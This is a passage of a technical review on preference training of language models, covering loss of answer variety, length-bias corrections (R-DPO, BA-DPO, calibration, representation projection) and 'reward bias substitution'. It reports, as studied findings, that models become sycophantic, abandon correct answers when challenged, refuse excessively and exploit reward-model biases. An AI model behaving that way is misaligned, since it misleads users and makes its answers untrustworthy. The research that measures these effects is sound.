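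These figures don't show that DPO narrows answers more than PPO with a learned reward would, because the reinforcement learning here used tasks with checkable results, where all correct answers can earn the same reward. It also had no KL penalty, yet RL-Zero kept almost all its variety, so β alone doesn't reliably predict how much variety a model will lose.

Earlier studies cited by Karouzos and colleagues also disagree about which training stage reduces variety most. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety in summaries, while Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest drop after DPO in story writing. Dang and colleagues blamed SFT for a loss of variety in reasoning. But SFT doesn't always reduce variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, it moved variety towards the level in the target data, whether the model started above or below it.

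Some of the lost variety is mistakes that training has removed. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on a set of basic programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following explicit instructions. Most of the loss on the instruction test was therefore reduced variety among correct answers.

In story writing, the Think and Instruct versions beat the base model more than 97% of the time, but their stories were much more alike in meaning. The Think version's wording became more varied, though, so counting distinct phrases would not have revealed this similarity. RL-Zero's stories were about as varied as the base model's but won only about half of their comparisons, because its training had not rewarded good stories.

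### Recovering variety

Changing which answers count as chosen can keep variety in direct training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which selects high-quality but rare answers for preference training. This works against typicality bias in the data without requiring a different algorithm.

Changing the prompt can also make a model's answers more varied after training. Zhang and colleagues asked a model for several answters at once, with a probability for each, instead of asking for one answer repeatedly. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

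The stated probabilities may not be why the method helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a prompt that simply asks for all possible answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answer set using the simple prompt and 77.6% using the original version of Zhang and colleagues' prompt. Llama 8B covered 92.4% and 89.3%, respectively.

Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic about fixes applied after training, because switching off the Think version's written reasoning didn't restore variety. But they sampled one answer at a time, and a model that nearly always tells the same joke may produce many others when asked for a list.

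## Can length bias be removed without creating another bias?

Researchers have several ways to make preference-trained models write shorter answers, but few have checked what else changes when the answers get shorter. These methods can remove length that was useful, and they can also push the policy towards another feature that the reward overvalues. Lamparth and colleagues call the second problem reward bias substitution.

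### R-DPO's penalty per token

The best-known correction for DPO is R-DPO, the length penalty that Park and colleagues used in the experiments described earlier. They start from the RLHF objective, charge the policy α for every token, and repeat the derivation of DPO:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The optimal policy has the same form as before, with $r - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r$. Solving for the reward gives

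$$r(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) + \alpha|y| + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the optimal policy's implicit reward. The last term cancels, as it did for DPO, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(z + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big]$$

where $z$ is the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and the rejected answer.

The new term acts as a penalty on length, despite its plus sign. When the chosen answer is longer, the term raises the predicted probability that it wins, so the policy learns less from the pair. The weight on the pair's update is $\sigma(-z-\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|))$. With α = 0.01 and equal log-ratios, the weight is 0.27 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. Ordinary DPO would give both pairs a weight of 0.5.

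If the labels reward each token by $a$, the penalty changes the growth in average length at the optimum from $as^2/\beta$ to

$$\Delta = \frac{(a-\alpha)\,s^2}{\beta}$$

The earlier rough estimate of $a$ for HH was 0.003, so α = 0.01 should make answers shorter than the reference model's. Park and colleagues found that they were still slightly longer, though much closer to the reference model's length than ordinary DPO's answers were. Either the estimate is too low, or part of the length that DPO adds doesn't come from a reward for length in the labels.

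At the same β, the penalty slightly raised the win rate on HH and slightly lowered it on TL;DR, but neither difference was statistically significant. This is a good result for the penalty, because the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour longer answers. The much larger gains mentioned earlier, of about 20% and 15%, came from comparing runs with similar answer lengths but different values of β. The penalised policy had also moved further from the reference model, so these gains show that the penalty lets developers train the policy further from the reference without the usual growth in length, but not that it improves answers by itself.

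Lamparth and colleagues, however, list R-DPO as one of five works, out of the 30 they surveyed, in which true reward fell in at least one setting. The strength of the length penalty, α, may matter. Park and colleagues report α = 0.05 for one TL;DR experiment but 0.2 and 0.5 for another. With α = 0.5 and equal log-ratios, a pair whose chosen summary is only ten tokens longer than the rejected one would get a weight of 0.007, so it would barely affect training.

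### When the penalty is too strong

*BA-DPO* shows more clearly how R-DPO can overcorrect. Its length experiments use MultiPref, a dataset of about 31,000 votes from 227 annotators. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won 73% of the votes, a log-odds of 0.99. The log-odds stayed between 0.91 and 1.05 when the threshold was 1.25, 2 or 3 times as many words. The annotators preferred longer answers, but the size of the difference didn't seem to matter much to them.

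R-DPO's penalty, by contrast, grows with every token. With α = 0.005, it cancels the annotators' preference for the longer answer, a log-odds of 0.99, when the answers differ by about 200 tokens. With α = 0.02, it does so at about 50 tokens and outweighs that preference at any larger difference.

The table shows results for two models. The accuracy gap is the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs that differ clearly in length minus its accuracy on other pairs, in percentage points. A policy that has learned the annotators' preference for longer responses predicts their votes better when the lengths differ, so its gap is positive.

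| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B: tokens | Accuracy gap | Llama 3.1 8B: tokens | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | +12.6 | 378 | +9.5 |
| R-DPO (α = 0.005) | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | +8.8 | 383 | +6.1 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | +1.9 | 344 | +3.4 |

R-DPO removed most of the added length but turned the gap negative for both models. The paper describes this as inverting the bias, but the inversion is mild. In a single run with the smaller model, the implicit reward matched 46.9% of votes on pairs that differed in length. If its choices were otherwise unrelated to the votes, it preferred the longer answer about 43% of the time, compared with 80% for DPO.

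SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens from the two answers, made the small model's answers longer than DPO did. For the larger model, the difference was within the noise. Lu and colleagues had mostly found that SamPO produced shorter answers than DPO, so its effect on length depends on the data or the model. SamPO reduced the accuracy gap on both models, so a policy can write longer answers even when its implicit reward is less biased toward length on held-out pairs.

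With α = 0.02, R-DPO shortened the small model's answers to 138 tokens, less than half the length of the SFT model's, and a reward model scored them below the SFT model's. The share of answers with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO. *BA-DPO* describes this as optimisation pressure moving from length to formatting.

That is the most direct sign of substitution in a DPO-style method, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single run in which the policy had collapsed. The formatting rate was also adjusted to the SFT model's distribution of lengths, so it must depend heavily on the few long answers that remained. With α = 0.005, formatting did not clearly increase over ordinary DPO for either model.

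### Estimating the bias from the votes

BA-DPO, the method that the paper proposes, learns the size of the correction during training. In its simplest version, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(z + \theta\,d)$$

where $d$ is 1 if only the chosen answer is long, −1 if only the rejected one is, and 0 if neither is much longer than the other. The parameter θ measures how strongly the annotators favour long answers, and training fits it together with the policy. A longer version of the method gives each annotator a separate θ. The policies come out almost the same, because a policy can't see who will judge its answer and so can learn only the bias that the annotators share.

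BA-DPO removed about half of the length that DPO had added and brought the accuracy gap close to zero. Some of the remaining length may be useful, but we can't tell from the votes. The paper proves that raising every annotator's length bias θ by the same amount, and lowering the reward of long answers to match, leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. The votes therefore fit equally well whether long answers are better or all the annotators are biased towards them. BA-DPO resolves this ambiguity by starting θ at zero and training from the reference model. In practice, most of the shared preference for long answers ends up in θ and not in the policy.

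The method also corrects only the features a developer specifies. To test this, the researchers added signatures to UltraFeedback answers and simulated annotators who, on average, favoured names associated with women and names associated with Black Americans. The SFT model chose each kind of name about half the time. The table shows the probability the small model gave each kind after training.

| Training | Women's names | Names associated with Black Americans |
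|---|---|---|
| DPO | 96% | 99% |
| BA-DPO, correcting both biases | 55% | 61% |
| BA-DPO, correcting only the bias towards women's names | 84% | 99% |

Correcting only the bias toward women's names left the other bias in place, and that bias undid most of the correction. The policy could still satisfy it by signing with Black women's names, which kept women's names common. The result comes from a single run with artificial labels, but it shows how a correlation between two features can undermine a correction that targets only one of them.

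### Corrections to the reward model

When training uses a separate reward model, developers can correct the reward before using it to train the policy. ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the reward model two outputs. Training pushes one to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and reinforcement learning then uses only the second. Zhang and colleagues similarly score content and format separately. However, an output that is uncorrelated with length in the training data can still depend on length when it scores the policy's answers.

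Bu, Huo and colleagues argued in 2025 that corrections like these often go too far and hurt the trained model. They let the weight on length vary with the prompt, since a request for an essay calls for a longer answer than a request for a date. This should reduce overcorrection, but their method is among the five for which Lamparth and colleagues found a fall in true reward.

Calibration can correct an existing reward model's scores without training a new model. In 2025, Zeyu Huang, Zihan Qiu and colleagues used a smooth curve to estimate the average reward at each length, then subtracted the average for each answer's length from its score. By construction, the corrected scores have almost no correlation with length across the whole set of answers.

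Training a policy, however, depends on how rewards differ between its answers to the same prompt. Suppose that answers to simple questions are around 100 tokens long with an average reward of 0, answers to complex questions are around 500 tokens long with an average reward of 4, and length makes no difference among answers to the same question. Reward still rises by 0.01 per token across all answers. Subtracting that trend brings the overall correlation between length and reward close to zero, but it also penalizes answers to the same question by 1 for every 100 extra tokens, which biases the reward towards short answers.

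Lamparth and colleagues tested the calibration on five reward models with best-of-N sampling. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four recent reward models favoured shorter answers after calibration, three of them with a stronger correlation than before. On school mathematics, all five models favoured longer answers after calibration. The length-controlled win rate fell for two models and rose for two others, and mathematical accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one.

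### Removing a length direction

*One Bias After Another* corrects the reward model's internal representation instead of its score. The researchers take pairs of correct solutions to the same mathematics problem, one concise and one verbose, and record the vector that the reward model computes at the end of each. The average difference between verbose and concise vectors gives a direction $p$, scaled to length one. They then remove the part of every vector $h$ that lies along it:

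$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The reward model scores $h'$ as usual. This requires no retraining and no assumption about how reward changes with length.

In the mathematics test described earlier, this correction narrowed the difference in accuracy between concise and verbose correct solutions. It had to correct opposite biases in different models. The older DeBERTa model hardly distinguished concise correct solutions from incorrect ones, but often preferred verbose correct solutions to incorrect ones. Several recent reward models penalised verbosity and sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a verbose correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, so the paper attributes the new bias to overcorrection.

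This is probably part of the explanation, but the verbose solutions were also unusual because an 8-billion-parameter model had produced them by rewriting correct solutions to be longer. A reward model could reasonably score such solutions lower for being tedious, but it should not score them below wrong answers.

A reward model can penalise length in one test and favour it in another, so a statement such as "this reward model favours long answers" may hold for only some prompts. On RewardBench 2, the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.27 with length before the correction. The correction raised this slightly, to 0.31, because it was counteracting a penalty for verbosity. For the DeBERTa model, the same procedure lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07.

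The researchers also used the corrected rewards to select answers from 64 candidates. The average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval, and the length-controlled win rate rose for four of the five reward models. On school mathematics, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

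This makes it the best-supported correction to the reward, with some reservations. For the AlpacaEval test, the researchers estimated the direction from other AlpacaEval prompts and not from mathematics, so the method may need new examples for each kind of task. They didn't train a policy with the corrected rewards. The comparison in which it beat the calibration method comes from the same research group, since three of the paper's five authors also worked on the study by Lamparth and colleagues.

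The same method failed on sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favored responses that agreed with it on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing the preference for agreeing with users who were right, or causing other problems.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

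The main experiment on reward bias substitution used reinforcement learning. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using the Skywork reward model just mentioned. They subtracted a length penalty from its score:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100}$$

They ran 600 training steps with λ = 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value. To measure accuracy and confidence, they had the trained models answer general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, which have no answer options, and state the probability that each answer was right.

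| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error (points) | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| Gives up a correct answer when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. But TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by 4, and confidence predicted less reliably which answers were right. Training without the penalty had changed neither accuracy nor confidence much, so the penalty caused the damage. MMLU scores stayed the same, perhaps because each answer is only the letter of one of the options. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed the damage and concluded that the correction had worked.

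Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to confidence. Reward models penalise hedging, and hedges add words, so a length penalty further encourages the policy to drop them. The direction of the results fits this explanation, but it explains only part of them. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of the 19 extra points came from lower accuracy. An ordinary overcorrection that damaged the model's answers could account for most of the increase.

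The experiment also didn't test whether the reward for confidence had become more important. The researchers suggest testing this by comparing the rewards of answers to the same prompt that differ in confidence but not in length. They also didn't count refusals, though refusals could have lowered the accuracy score.

The results at λ = 8 varied a lot between seeds, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for TriviaQA accuracy. At λ = 4, most of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and all the TriviaQA measures rely on grades from the same LLM judge. The form of the penalty may matter, since subtracted penalties also did badly in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*.

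Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues that gives some independent support for the broader claim. Miao and colleagues added a similar penalty to PPO for three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The win rate still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal. However, Miao and colleagues showed the refusals only through examples and didn't compare their frequency with a run without the penalty.

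### Why a fixed test set can't show what moved

Most tests of a corrected reward score a fixed set of answers. Such a test can show that the reward no longer rises with length on those answers. The policy's later behavior, however, depends on how length correlates with other features in the answers it could write.

A formula makes this concrete. Suppose that the features of the reference model's answers are jointly normal, that the uncorrected reward includes a bonus of $g$ per unit of length, and that a correction removes it. The average of another feature $f$ under the optimal policy then changes by

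$$\Delta_f = -\frac{g\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\text{length},\, f)}{\beta}$$

Removing the bonus lowers quality if longer answers from the reference model tend to be better and raises it if they tend to be worse, but the formula contains no information about the test set.

Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove that no score on a fixed set can distinguish the possible outcomes. They change only the reference model and keep the reward, the correction and the test set the same. The table shows their four cases, where confidence represents a second feature that the reward overvalues.

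| The reference model's longer answers are | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Their classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, and equally confident | None | Rises | Success |
| Worse, and more confident | Falls | Rises | Contaminated success |
| Slightly better, and more confident | Falls | Falls slightly | Bias substitution |
| Better, and equally confident | None | Falls | Overcorrection |

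The test set is the same in all four cases, so every score on it is identical. More test answers of the same kind would not help distinguish the cases, and neither would perfect knowledge of each answer's true quality.

The classification counts any change in another irrelevant feature as redirection, even when that feature becomes less common. In the third row, confidence falls, so the policy hasn't swapped one excess for another in the ordinary sense. Confidence would rise only if the reference model's longer answers were less confident than its shorter ones. This is plausible for answers that are long because of hedging, and the GRPO result would require it.

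The proof also assumes that the test answers come from a different distribution than the reference model's. If the test answers are sampled from the reference model, researchers can weight each one in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the optimal policy would do. This estimate becomes unreliable when the optimal policy favours answers that the reference model rarely gives, as it often does at low β.

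Ranking tests also miss changes in the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, but has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling β. A correction that happens to shrink the rewards can therefore shorten answers just by making the policy learn less of everything the reward favors.

### Evidence that could tell removal from substitution

Researchers have to compare a policy optimised for the original reward with one optimised for the corrected reward to see what a correction does. If true quality rises and the other irrelevant features stay the same, the correction succeeded. A fall in quality suggests overcorrection if those features are unchanged, or substitution of another bias if one of them has changed. Best-of-N sampling or a short run of PPO or GRPO is enough for a first check, as long as the measure of quality is independent of the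 reward.

When quality falls, the same comparison can show whether a weaker correction would have worked. Lamparth and colleagues suggest repeating the test with different fractions of the length bonus removed. If quality improves at some fractions, the full correction was too strong. If it never improves, length probably carried useful information that the correction removed.

Few published works come close to this standard. Besides the five with a fall in true reward, Lamparth and colleagues found 12 that reported better quality from the trained policy but didn't track enough other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the policy's quality. Even a thorough test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures, so a developer who tracks length, confidence and sycophancy could still miss a shift towards formatting.

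### How the argument extends to DPO

DPO has no separate reward to correct, but a developer can correct its implicit reward instead. A trained policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward. If the developer subtracts a length term from that reward and optimises the result, the same four cases in the table apply.

R-DPO and SamPO instead change the loss and train a new policy, so the proof doesn't cover them directly. But at its theoretical optimum, R-DPO gives the same policy as RLHF with a penalty of α per token, the same form of penalty as in the GRPO experiment. There is no obvious reason for R-DPO to be safer, although nobody has yet repeated that experiment with it. Comparing the policies before and after the correction also works for these methods, and for SimPO, whose loss has no reference model.

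Park and colleagues' measurements show that testing DPO for length bias on a fixed set of answers can be misleading. With a strong length penalty, the implicit reward fell with length on answers from the preference data but still rose with length on the policy's own answers. That rise may not all be a learned preference, as explained earlier, but a test on the preference data alone would have suggested a bias toward shorter answers.

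### Length and sycophancy

A length correction could also affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 open-ended responses from eight models to Reddit posts by people who, other users said, had behaved badly. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. When the models had to give a simple verdict, the verdict was not reliably related to length.

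A likely reason is that disagreement takes more explaining. Telling someone they did nothing wrong can take one sentence, while criticism usually comes with reasons and some tact. If so, the formula above implies that penalizing length would make endorsement more common, and that rewarding length would have been making it less common.

The GRPO experiment showed no clear effect of the length penalty on how often the model gave up correct answers when challenged. It gave up 58% of them without the penalty and 60% with the strongest one, a difference well within the margin of error. But the test used factual questions, and the model already gave up most of its correct answers before training. Nobody has yet tested whether a length penalty makes a model more likely to excuse bad behaviour when someone asks it for advice.
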